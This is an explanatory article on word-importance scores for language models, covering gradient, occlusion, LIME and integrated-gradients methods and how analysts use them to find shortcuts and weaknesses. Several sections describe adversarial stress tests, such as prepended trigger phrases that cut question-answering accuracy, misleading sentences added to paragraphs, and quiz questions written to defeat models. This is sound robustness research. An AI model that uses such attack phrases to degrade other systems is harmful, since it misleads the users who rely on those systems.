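# Using word-importance scores to debug language models, extract rules and find weaknesses

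## What a word-importance score is and how an analyst uses it

A word-importance score is a number that measures how much one word of a language model's input contributed to a particular output. Researchers also call these scores attributions or salience scores, and they call the procedures that compute them attribution methods. Most people encounter the scores as highlights on the input text, where higher-scoring words are coloured more strongly.

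A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are set during training. Nobody can read those numbers and see why the model answered as it did. Word-importance scores give a partial explanation by showing which parts of the input made a difference. People who build or audit models use the scores to look for faults, write down rules a model has learned, and repair models that learned the wrong thing. Critics doubt that the scores can support these uses.

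### From one question to a claim about the model

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined a system that answers questions about photographs. The system was shown a brick building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It correctly answered "very". When the researchers scored the words of the question, only a few, such as "how" and "bricks", scored high, and most of the others were close to zero. That is odd, because a person would consider "symmetrical" the most important word.

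From the scores, an analyst might guess that the answer does not depend on "symmetrical" at all. Anyone can check this without looking inside the system, by changing the question. The system still answers "very" when asked "how spherical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" or how fast the bricks are speaking.

One strange question proves little about a model, so the analyst then scores many inputs and looks for words that repeatedly score high or low. In this case, generic words like "what", "how" and "there" kept scoring high, while nouns often scored very low. The analyst can now guess that the model as a whole gets the type of answer from a few generic words and most of the rest from the picture. To test this, the analyst systematically changes many questions and counts how often the answers change. The developers might then collect better training data, alter the design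 of the network, show users which words had no effect, or keep the system out of use.

Computing the scores is mechanical, but spotting a pattern and turning it into a guess takes judgement. The analyst then tests the guess with an ordinary experiment that anyone could run without having seen the scores. The scores help the analyst choose which test to run, but if the guess passes, the evidence for it comes from the test. If the analyst skips the test, the scores are the only evidence. Much of the disagreement about the method is over how often analysts skip the test, and whether they would have thought of the right one without the scores.

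### What a scoring method needs

Every method explains a single number. For the photograph system, this is the probability of the answer "very". The choice is much less obvious for a model that writes whole sentences. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a score for such a model has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies which output it explains.

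The model also turns each word, or each piece of a longer word, into a word embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers learned in training. Methods that look inside the network produce a result for each number in that list, so the analyst has to combine these results into one score per word.

Most methods also compare the input, explicitly or implicitly, with a baseline, which is an uninformative input against which they measure contributions. People do something similar when they blame a cause, because they have in mind what would have happened without it. For their baseline, Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the photograph and replaced the question with an empty one, made of the filler that pads short inputs. They left out questions for which the empty question already produced the same answer, since there was no change of answer for the words to explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan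 (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend an embedding of all zeros for text. They acknowledge that no real word has that embedding, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. A different baseline can give different scores for the same model and input.

### Five simpler methods

The gradient gives, for each number in a word's embedding, the rate at which the model's output would rise or fall if that number changed very slightly. Averaging these rates gives one signed score per word. Neural network software already computes gradients for training, so getting the scores takes very little computation. However, the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" changes the embedding by more than that.

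The gradient norm measures the size of the slopes but not their direction. The usual version squares the slopes, adds them and takes the square root; another adds up their absolute values. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) found both in use, along with the plain average. Because a gradient norm is never negative, it can show that the output is sensitive to a word, but not whether the word counted for or against that output.

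Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The idea comes from linear models, where people have long checked a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. The products add up exactly to the output for a linear function with no constant term, but generally not for a neural network.

Occlusion removes or masks a word, runs the model again and records the change. If removing a word lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the word scores 0.6. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version. They took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and scored each word by the proportion by which erasing it increased this value. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but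 its reported scores follow this version.) Negative scores were more instructive, because they identify words that made the model less likely to choose the correct label. In the film review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" scored −0.83, which means that erasing it made the model give a higher probability to the correct label, positive.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) extended this to many words at a time with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many copies of the input, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. The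 analyst caps the number of words in the formula, and the coefficient of each remaining word is its score. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the model. But a linear formula may be a poor summary if the model behaves irregularly even close to the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the formula fits the copies.

These methods are old for the field but still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own scores with those from gradient times input, occlusion and LIME on six large language models.

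### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues first tried to judge existing methods by experiment. If deleting the highest-scoring parts of an input lowered the output, the scores might be right, or the network might never have been trained on inputs with missing parts and would have failed whichever parts were deleted. If the scores looked absurd, the method might be bad, or the method might be good and the model might behave absurdly. The researchers could find no test that told these cases apart, so they started from axioms, which are properties any reasonable method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

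Write F for the output under explanation, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, both as lists of embedding numbers. Now move from the baseline to the input in a straight line. At a fraction α of the way, the point is x′ + α(x − x′). Integrated gradients takes the slope at every point on this line, averages it, and multiplies the average by the distance that the number in question travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

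A word's score is the sum of these values over the entries of its embedding. No computer evaluates the integral exactly, so in practice the program takes m evenly spaced points and averages the slopes there:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, though a translation system with a very irregular output needed 100 to 1,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that with one point and a baseline of zero, the sum is the gradient times the input.

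The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. This holds because, at each point on the line, the rate at which F changes is the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by how fast its entry is changing. Adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change, and the formula splits that total by entry. So if the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 for the full question and 0.1 for the empty one, the words' scores add up to 0.8. The analyst can also use completeness to check the computation. If the sum of the computed scores is far from the total change, m is too small.

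A function with one input shows why averaging along the line helps. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The change in x caused all of this rise, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, to get one half. It then multiplies this average by the distance of 2 to get a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

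The sum only approximates the correct score of 1. With 20 points, nine fall on the rising part, one lands on the corner (where software normally sets the slope to 0) and ten fall on the flat part, so the score is 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. An analyst who ran the completeness check would see 0.9 instead of 1 and use more points. With 300, the score is 0.993.

The gradient's failure here breaks an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score. Real networks often break this axiom when they give one answer a probability near 1, because the output has flattened out and the gradient at the input shrinks towards zero, even for the words that led to that answer. Any method with completeness satisfies sensitivity automatically, since the one changed feature must account for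 the entire change in output.

Their other main axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores. Training can reach the same function through different settings of a network's internal numbers, and scores that varied with those settings would partly reflect how the network is built, not just what it computes. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because slopes depend only on the function. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. They work backwards through the network one layer at a time using finite differences, which generally don't combine correctly across layers as slopes do. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks that each of these methods scores differently.

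An analyst can accept the mathematics and still have reservations about the axiom of implementation invariance. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies several assumptions that usually go unstated in this field, including that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Implementation invariance comes close to assuming this. An analyst who only wants to know what the output depends on has no reason to object, but the axiom might trouble someone who wants to know how the network reached that output.

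The 2017 paper also argued that only integrated gradients satisfies its axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms. They also note that integrated gradients is sometimes undefined. For example, if F is the larger of two inputs that rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes that the method needs do not exist anywhere on the line.

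Even when the scores are well defined, an analyst still has to choose between methods that can disagree. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so the slope for x₂ is 0 and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley method, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings, switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. The output stays at 0 until both inputs have been raised, so whichever is raised second gets the full credit of 1, and the average over the two orders is (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

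Most of the other methods can be worked out by hand on the same two functions, with occlusion resetting one number at a time to its baseline value:

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 | min(x₁, x₂), from (0, 0) to (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Gradient norm | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | (1, 0) |
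| Shapley | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Actual change in output | 1 | 1 |

For the minimum, the occlusion scores add up to 2 even though the output changed by only 1, because removing either number returns the output to 0. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing a single number, whereas integrated gradients measures which number limited the output as it rose. If a model needs two words together before it gives a certain answer, an analyst with occlusion scores may conclude that both are essential, and one with integrated gradients may conclude that only one of them counts. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should state those assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues add that such scores, including those from their own method, don't show how the inputs interact or what logic the network follows.

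### What the analyst is looking for

Models often rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are not sound reasons for it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using posts from internet newsgroups. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME then showed that it had classified one message using header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages came from the same newsgroups and had the same quirk, so the high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

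The bricks question illustrates a different fault, overstability, in which a model fails to change its answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrast this with the better-known oversensitivity of image classifiers, which can change their label after a disturbance too faint for a person to see, even though the meaning stays the same. In their example, an overstable model treats a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 the same as one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881.

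A high score on a word that should not matter points to a possible shortcut, which the analyst can test by adding the word to other inputs or removing it. A score near zero on a word that should matter points to possible overstability, which the analyst can test by replacing the word. However, a low score does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same after the replacement. With an empty question as the baseline, a low score for "symmetrical" means only that the word adds little compared with filler. The answer could still change if the word were replaced with "spherical", so the researchers tested that change.

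Defenders claim three uses for word scores, including finding weaknesses in this way and extracting rules. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to predict what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. They then scored the words to find trigger words, whose presence pushes the model towards a particular output. "How many" pushed it towards a number, which matched existing hand-written rules. "Total number" did too, which suggested a new rule. But "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, pushed the model towards yes or no, which would make a bad rule. These examples are illustrations, and the researchers did not measure how often such rules match the model.

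The third use is repairing a model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without machine learning expertise greatly improved a newsgroup classifier by choosing words for it to ignore after seeing LIME's scores. A repair can also uncover another fault. On the same data, once the message headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which would be no more useful than the headers for classifying messages from elsewhere.

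### Two reasons for doubt

Bastings and colleagues used four methods to score the words in a sentence from a film review, all on the same copy of BERT, a language model from Google. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. LIME and gradient times input both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had attached a sentiment to the actor's name could not have told whether this example supported or undermined that suspicion.

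Jacovi and Goldberg warn against choosing the highlights that look most sensible. They distinguish plausible scores, which convince a person, from faithful scores, which reflect what the model used. Scores can easily be one without the other, and people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the scores. They also warn against inferring that scores are faithful because they help people perform a task. Suppose a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and would do better with the program than without it, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful highlights may be the worst case when the stakes are high,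 as when a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They consider it unproductive to keep collecting counterexamples, because any short explanation of a complicated model leaves something out and so will fail on some input. Instead of dismissing scores as useless, they would measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the job. This seems right, but designing the measurement is the hard part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and if the changes are of a kind that appeared in training. Both common approaches fail this test, because gradients describe smaller changes than a person would ever make to a text, and masking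 produces inputs that the model was never trained on.

Both the scores and analysts' interpretations of them are open to doubt. Even if the scores were perfectly faithful, the analyst would still have to decide which patterns count, what they mean and when to stop looking. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations more than was justified.

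## The case that word scores reveal weaknesses which accuracy hides

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. High accuracy is a good sign only if the test set resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. Mudrakarta and colleagues observe that this resemblance is hard to check by hand because the datasets are so large.

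Almost everyone is an expert at answering questions, so people can read a single question and say which words matter and what each is for. If the word scores differ from that judgement, the analyst has found a possible fault, even if the model's answer is correct, and can write new questions of a kind that the test set lacks.

This argument works only if the scores are faithful. Mudrakarta and colleagues check that with the same experiments they use to expose faults. If the scores are right, adding or removing high-scoring words should change the model's answers, and swapping low-scoring words should mostly not. The argument also assumes that a good model needs the words a person would consider important, which isn't always true. If a photograph shows one man and nothing else that moves, a system can answer "what is the man doing?" without the word "man".

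They studied three trained systems, which answered questions about photographs, tables and paragraphs, without retraining any of them. These systems and those in the other experiments below date from roughly 2017 to 2020, so their failures are weak evidence about the models now in use. The experiments are better evidence of whether word scores help researchers find faults that accuracy misses.

### Questions about photographs

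The photograph system answered 61.1% of the validation questions correctly, at a time when the best system got 66.7%. Its dataset, VQA 1.0, has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The system chooses every answer from the 3,000 most common answers in its training data.

Mudrakarta and colleagues devised an overstability test to measure how few words the system needed. They scored the words in many questions and ranked the vocabulary by how often each word was among the highest-scoring. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and recorded the accuracy as they increased the number of allowed words from zero to 5,305.

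With only the word "color" left in the questions, the system kept more than 50% of its original accuracy. Most questions don't contain "color", so in most cases the system received an empty question. With no words left, it still kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, which means it got about 27% of the questions right without reading them. The result for empty questions is more surprising, and anyone can obtain it without scoring any words.

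The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", which fits the guess that the system got the type of answer from generic words. But the ranking counts how often a word scores high, so it favours words that are common in questions. The paper gives no curve for words ranked by frequency alone, and that curve might look much the same.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had found something similar without word scores. They gave three systems progressively longer beginnings of each question. One system had a final accuracy of 54%. After seeing half of each question, it had already settled on its final answer for 40% of the questions and reached 68% of its final accuracy. With the photograph alone it got 24% right, or about 44% of its final accuracy, nearly the same share as in the 2018 study. They also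 deleted one class of words at a time. Deleting question words such as "what" affected the answers most, and deleting pronouns affected them least.

Mudrakarta and colleagues say that their test explains this earlier result and goes beyond it. Several of the top-scoring words come at the start of a question, which is why the start is often enough. But "color" often comes in the middle, where cutting off the end of the question cannot isolate it. The advantage is modest, since deleting words by class had already suggested that the question words were important.

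The two studies reached different conclusions about how much their systems relied on the image. Mudrakarta and colleagues inferred from accuracy on empty questions that their system relied largely on the image. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that their systems' answers depended much more on the question, because adding the question to the image changed about 40% more answers than adding the image to the question. The systems were different, so both conclusions could be right. But accuracy on empty questions is weak evidence of reliance on the image, because a system that always gave the most common answer would get some questions right without the question or the image. The word scores can't resolve the disagreement, because the image was part of the baseline and the scores therefore leave out whatever it contributed.

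### Swapped subjects and added phrases

In their next experiment, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "tweet", "childhood" or "copyrights". "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" They did this with ten nouns. On average, the system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

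A question about what a tweet is doing has no correct answer, and a helpful person might well guess that the questioner meant the man. Still, the result shows that the subject made no difference to about three answers in four. The system did well on the test set because the subject was usually redundant there, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have known this.

The strongest evidence comes from phrases that add no meaning to a question. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three such phrases by hand, using generic words with high importance scores, and put them in front of every question. As controls, they did the same with three phrases made of low-scoring words.

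| Phrase in front of the question | Words in the phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | high-scoring | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | high-scoring | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | high-scoring | 31.7% |
| All three combined | high-scoring | 19% |
| "tell me" | low-scoring | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | low-scoring | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | low-scoring | 49.8% |
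| All three combined | low-scoring | 46.9% |

The paper calls the combined figure the "union" of the three attacks but does not define the term. It probably means that a question counts as correct only if the system answers it correctly with each of the three phrases in turn. If so, 19% is the worst case over three attempts, not the accuracy for a user who happened to write "in not many words".

Worst-case tests need controls, because almost anything looks fragile if it gets enough chances to fail. Jia and Liang asked people questions about paragraphs to which they had added a misleading sentence, and measured F1, which scores how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when the test used the most damaging of up to five versions of each paragraph, but only to 89.2 with one version chosen at random. People make occasional slips, and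 testing more versions catches more of them.

The control phrases in the photograph study also had three attempts, and they lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 42.1 for the high-scoring phrases. The system was therefore somewhat vulnerable to any unfamiliar opening, but far more vulnerable to openings made of high-scoring words. This is good evidence that the scores reflected something the system used.

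The controls are imperfect because two of the three have only two words, while the high-scoring phrases have four to six, and a longer phrase may lower accuracy more whatever it contains. But length can't explain why accuracy was 17.3 points lower with "in not many words" than with "answer this for me", since both have four words. Six handwritten phrases are still a small sample, and the researchers knew which ones they expected to lower accuracy.

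They say that the scores were crucial to writing the phrases. Nobody tested this by asking people to write such phrases without seeing the scores, and someone who knew that "how many" usually calls for a number might have thought of "in not many words" unaided. The experiment is stronger evidence that the scores describe the system accurately than that they help people come up with ideas.

### Questions about tables

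Neural Programmer, the second system, answers questions about Wikipedia tables. It got 33.5% of its validation questions right, the best result then available for a system trained only on questions and final answers. It turns each question into a four-step program, in which each step applies an operator, such as "max" or "first", to a column of the table. An analyst can therefore score the question's words separately for each choice of operator or column and see which words led to which step.

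One question was "which nation earned the most gold medals?" The program should have looked for the largest number in the gold column. Instead, it excluded the last row of the table and printed the nation in the first remaining row. The answer was correct because the table was sorted by gold medals, with the winner in the first row.

The scores explain why the system chose "first" at this step. With an empty question it would have chosen "max". The word "gold" scored 0.98 in favour of "first", and an extra input that records which column names match the question scored 1.96. Most of the other words counted against "first", including the word "most" at −0.62. The scores add up to 0.99, as completeness would require if the probability of "first" had risen from almost 0 to almost 1. On this reading, "most" correctly counted against "first" but was outweighed by "gold", which has nothing to do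 with the order of the rows.

This answer counts as correct in the accuracy figure. To find out how often the system depended on the order of the rows, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on altered tables that other researchers had generated, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. The tables existed before any words were scored, so a cautious developer could have run the same test without the scores, but in this case the scores gave the researchers a reason to run it.

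Some of the system's behavior also did not depend on the question. Given an empty question, it still produced a program, which Mudrakarta and colleagues call the default program for the table. On average, 36.9% of the operators it used for real questions were the same as in the default program. Two default programs accounted for 177 of the 320 tables the paper lists.

To find out what triggered each default, the researchers scored the column names. One program that excludes the last row was associated with names such as "rank", "total", "bronze", "silver" and "gold", which suggest medal tables. These tables often end with a row of totals, which a program looking for the largest number has to exclude. But because the default was triggered by the column names and not the entries, the system could not tell whether a particular table had a totals row. If it had none, the program could exclude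 a real country. This account of the fault is precise and believable, and it is hard to see how accuracy figures could have provided it. However, the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the fault caused.

The overstability test gave a similar result to the one for photographs. With a vocabulary of only five items, the system kept more than half of its accuracy, as long as it also had the extra input about matching columns. Four of the items were the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and the fifth was a marker that the system adds when part of the question matches the table. Other choices depended on words with no content. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator "next", and removing it produced a wrong answer. Deleting a list of such words from all questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%, and a similar deletion in the photograph system lowered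 it from 61.1% to 52.0%, according to Mudrakarta and colleagues' presentation slides. People often leave such words out of search queries, so this weakness could affect ordinary users.

For each operator, the researchers then listed the words that triggered it and used the irrelevant ones to write phrases. For example, "not" triggered "next", "last" and "min". Adding "in not a lot of words" to the beginning of the question lowered accuracy to 20.6%, and adding it to the end lowered it to 10.0%. With four such phrases combined, accuracy was 3.3%. With two control phrases combined, "please answer" and "do you know", which contain no trigger words, it was 27.1%.

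Comparing 3.3% with 27.1% exaggerates the difference, because four phrases had more chances to cause an error than two. The paper also reports that its first two phrases alone left 5.6%, which is a fairer comparison and still far below 27.1%. Each phrase with trigger words did more damage on its own than either control, both at the beginning of the question and at the end.

### Sentences added to a paragraph

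The third system answered questions by selecting words from a paragraph. Jia and Liang had already shown that such systems fail when someone adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph. Their program creates this sentence from the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites and names with similar names, inserting a fake answer, and turning the result into a statement, which people then correct. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Adding such sentences lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

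Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 100 examples to find out why only some of these sentences work. The ones that misled the system tended to keep the question's high-scoring words. In the question "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", "Super" scored low, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the system even though it replaced "Super" with "Champ". In a question about where the state of Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" scored high. A sentence that kept "Australia" misled the system, but one about New Zealand did not.

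They then took 1,000 added sentences, each paired with a question that the system had answered correctly on the original paragraph. Of these, 508 misled the system and 492 failed. Where the sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had scored high in the question, 63% failed. Among the rest, only 40% did. (The percentages imply about 400 sentences with a missing word and 600 without.)

This is a sizeable gap, but plain word overlap might explain much of it. By definition, a sentence that lacks a high-scoring noun lacks at least one word of the question, and Jia and Liang had already argued that these systems can't tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Their own figures support this, since the systems withstood the attack better on short questions. Of the questions that one system still answered correctly under attack, 32.7% had eight words or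 fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. They reasoned that changing one word of a short question leaves little overlap between the question and the added sentence. So we would expect a gap in this direction even if the word scores were worthless.

A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would compare sentences that share equally many words with their questions and differ only in whether the missing word scored high or low. The paper shows five failed sentences that worked after the researchers restored high-scoring nouns, but restoring a noun also increases the overlap, and in three of the five cases they also moved the sentence to the beginning of the paragraph. The "Super" and "Australia" examples suggest that the scores provide some information that overlap doesn't. The experiment with 1,000 sentences doesn't show how much, and of the three studies, it provides the weakest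 evidence for the method.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried the added phrases on a task where failures have consequences: answering blind people's questions about photographs they took, collected in the VizWiz dataset. Many of the questions can't be answered, often because the photograph doesn't show what the person asked about. A system should then reply that the question is unanswerable.

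VizWiz was too small to give reliable scores for common words, so Halbe computed the scores on a different system and dataset. The highest-scoring generic words were "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how". Halbe used them in phrases and tested the phrases on two systems trained for VizWiz. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz competition. The other had the same design as the photograph system of Mudrakarta and colleagues.

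Adding "in not many words" before the question lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53% to 42.3%. Combining it with "what is the answer to" lowered accuracy to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% that Pythia scored on empty questions. With both phrases added, Pythia labeled 97% of the questions unanswerable, compared with 58% when Halbe left the questions unchanged. This failure is safer for a blind user than a confident wrong answer, but it makes the system much less useful.

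These results show that the phrases could lower the accuracy of systems other than the one that supplied the scores. They are weaker evidence about the scores, because Halbe had no controls made of low-scoring words. One of the attacking phrases, "answer this for me", had been a control in the 2018 study, and it can be compared with "in not many words", which has the same number of words. In the 2018 study, "in not many words" left accuracy 17.3 points lower than "answer this for me" did. The difference was 4.0 points for Pythia and 1.4 for the other system. Accuracy could not fall as far on VizWiz, but the difference was smaller even as a proportion of the possible fall. Perhaps scores from one system are only a rough guide to another, or perhaps almost any unfamiliar opening would have disrupted these systems.

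Halbe also replaced words with low-scoring ones that changed the meaning of the question. The answer usually became "unanswerable", which is correct, and Halbe concluded that Pythia did not rely too heavily on the photograph. The subject swaps of 2018 had led to the opposite conclusion about an earlier system. But Pythia also called most ordinary questions unanswerable, so it may only have been returning to its usual answer.

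### Quiz writers who could see the highlights

In all these experiments, researchers read the scores and wrote simple phrases or swaps. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave the scores to skilled question writers. They used Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues that starts hard and gets easier, and the first player to recognise the answer interrupts. Quiz systems were already good at this. Some clues give the answer away to a machine trained on enough old questions. The word "martensite", for example, appears only in questions about steel.

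The researchers built a question-writing tool around a quiz system. As a writer typed, the tool showed the system's five best guesses, the point where it first answered correctly, and the question with its important words highlighted. The highlights came from gradient times input for a neural network, and from the search engine's record of matching words for a system that searched old questions and Wikipedia. The writer tried to make the system answer wrongly, or as late as possible, with a question that people could still answer by the end.

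One author began a question about Brahms with the name Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system recognised Brahms at once, and the author saw that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. When the author instead described Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guessed Chopin. The system later recognised the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the author translated it back into German.

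In this way 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against the search system and 406 against the neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the championship ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question left to read instead of 28.3%.

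The new questions were much harder for the systems. The accuracy of a neural network that the question writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on questions aimed at the search system. Questions aimed at the other neural network had less effect on systems they did not target, and almost none on the search system. The best quiz system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on questions written against the search system.

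The questions also exposed more varied weaknesses than researchers had found by adding fixed phrases. Wallace and colleagues examined 100 of them. In 38 the difficulty came partly from a reworded familiar clue, in 26 from a clue new to the systems, and in 25 from the need for several steps of reasoning. One question asked for the man honoured by the building where Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the system answered Martin Luther King.

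The highlights' contribution is less clear. The records of the question writers' edits include some clear successes. One writer saw "ellipse" and "parabola" highlighted in a question about conic sections and replaced the phrase containing them, and the system answered "sphere". But another kept rewriting the highlighted words in a question about the politician Huey Long, could not get the neural network to answer wrongly, and gave up. In interviews, several writers said the tool was most useful for exposing clues that earlier writers had used many times. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the system recognised it immediately. But the system's guess also changes at that point, so a writer could have noticed this without the highlights.

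Wallace and colleagues report no comparison group of writers who saw the guesses but not the highlights. The regular questions can't serve as one, because nobody wrote them to defeat a machine. So the study shows that skilled people with a live view of a model can find many weaknesses that accuracy hides, but not how much of this success was due to the word scores.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compared four sets of questions written to be hard for machines. It found that the quiz questions were the hardest for models relative to people in 2020, but that this advantage declined sharply over the next four years. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 80% of them correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues. For the new, harder set of questions in *GRACE*, professional writers saw the model's guess and confidence after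 each sentence, and the point at which it would have interrupted. The description of their tool does not mention word highlights. These writers had editors and a stronger model to write against, so the two projects aren't a controlled comparison, but they suggest that good writers can find a model's weak points from its answers alone.

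## The case that word scores can be turned into explicit rules

Programs that answer questions about tables have often relied on grammar rules written by people. Sundararajan and colleagues scored the words in questions to see whether they could get new rules from a trained network. In the nine questions they printed, the trigger words included "how many" and "total number" for numeric answers and "charles" for yes-or-no answers.

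Which of these to keep depends on what the rules are for. An engineer writing a question-answering program wants rules that are true of questions, so she has to test them against the correct answers. She already has "how many", so she tries out "total number" and throws "charles" away. An auditor describing the network wants rules that are true of the network, so he has to test them against the network's answers. For him, "charles" may be the most useful item on the list, because it is a bug that someone should fix.

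Neither test is difficult. One of the nine questions was "when did ed sheeran get his first number one of the year?", so the engineer can see that "number" alone would make a bad rule. "Total number" is safer, but it would fail on "which player has the highest total number of points?", where the answer is a name. The auditor has only one question about Charles Oakley, and it begins with "did", which is a good reason to expect a yes or no answer. He could put "charles" into questions that begin with "when" or "how many" and see whether the prediction changes. The paper reports no such tests.

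### Extracting phrases from a sentiment model

In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) used a procedure instead of a person to pick out the rules. They worked with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), then a standard network for text. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, after each word. At each update, a forget gate sets how much of each old number to keep, from none to all. After the last word, the network converts the memory into a score for each class, such as positive or negative.

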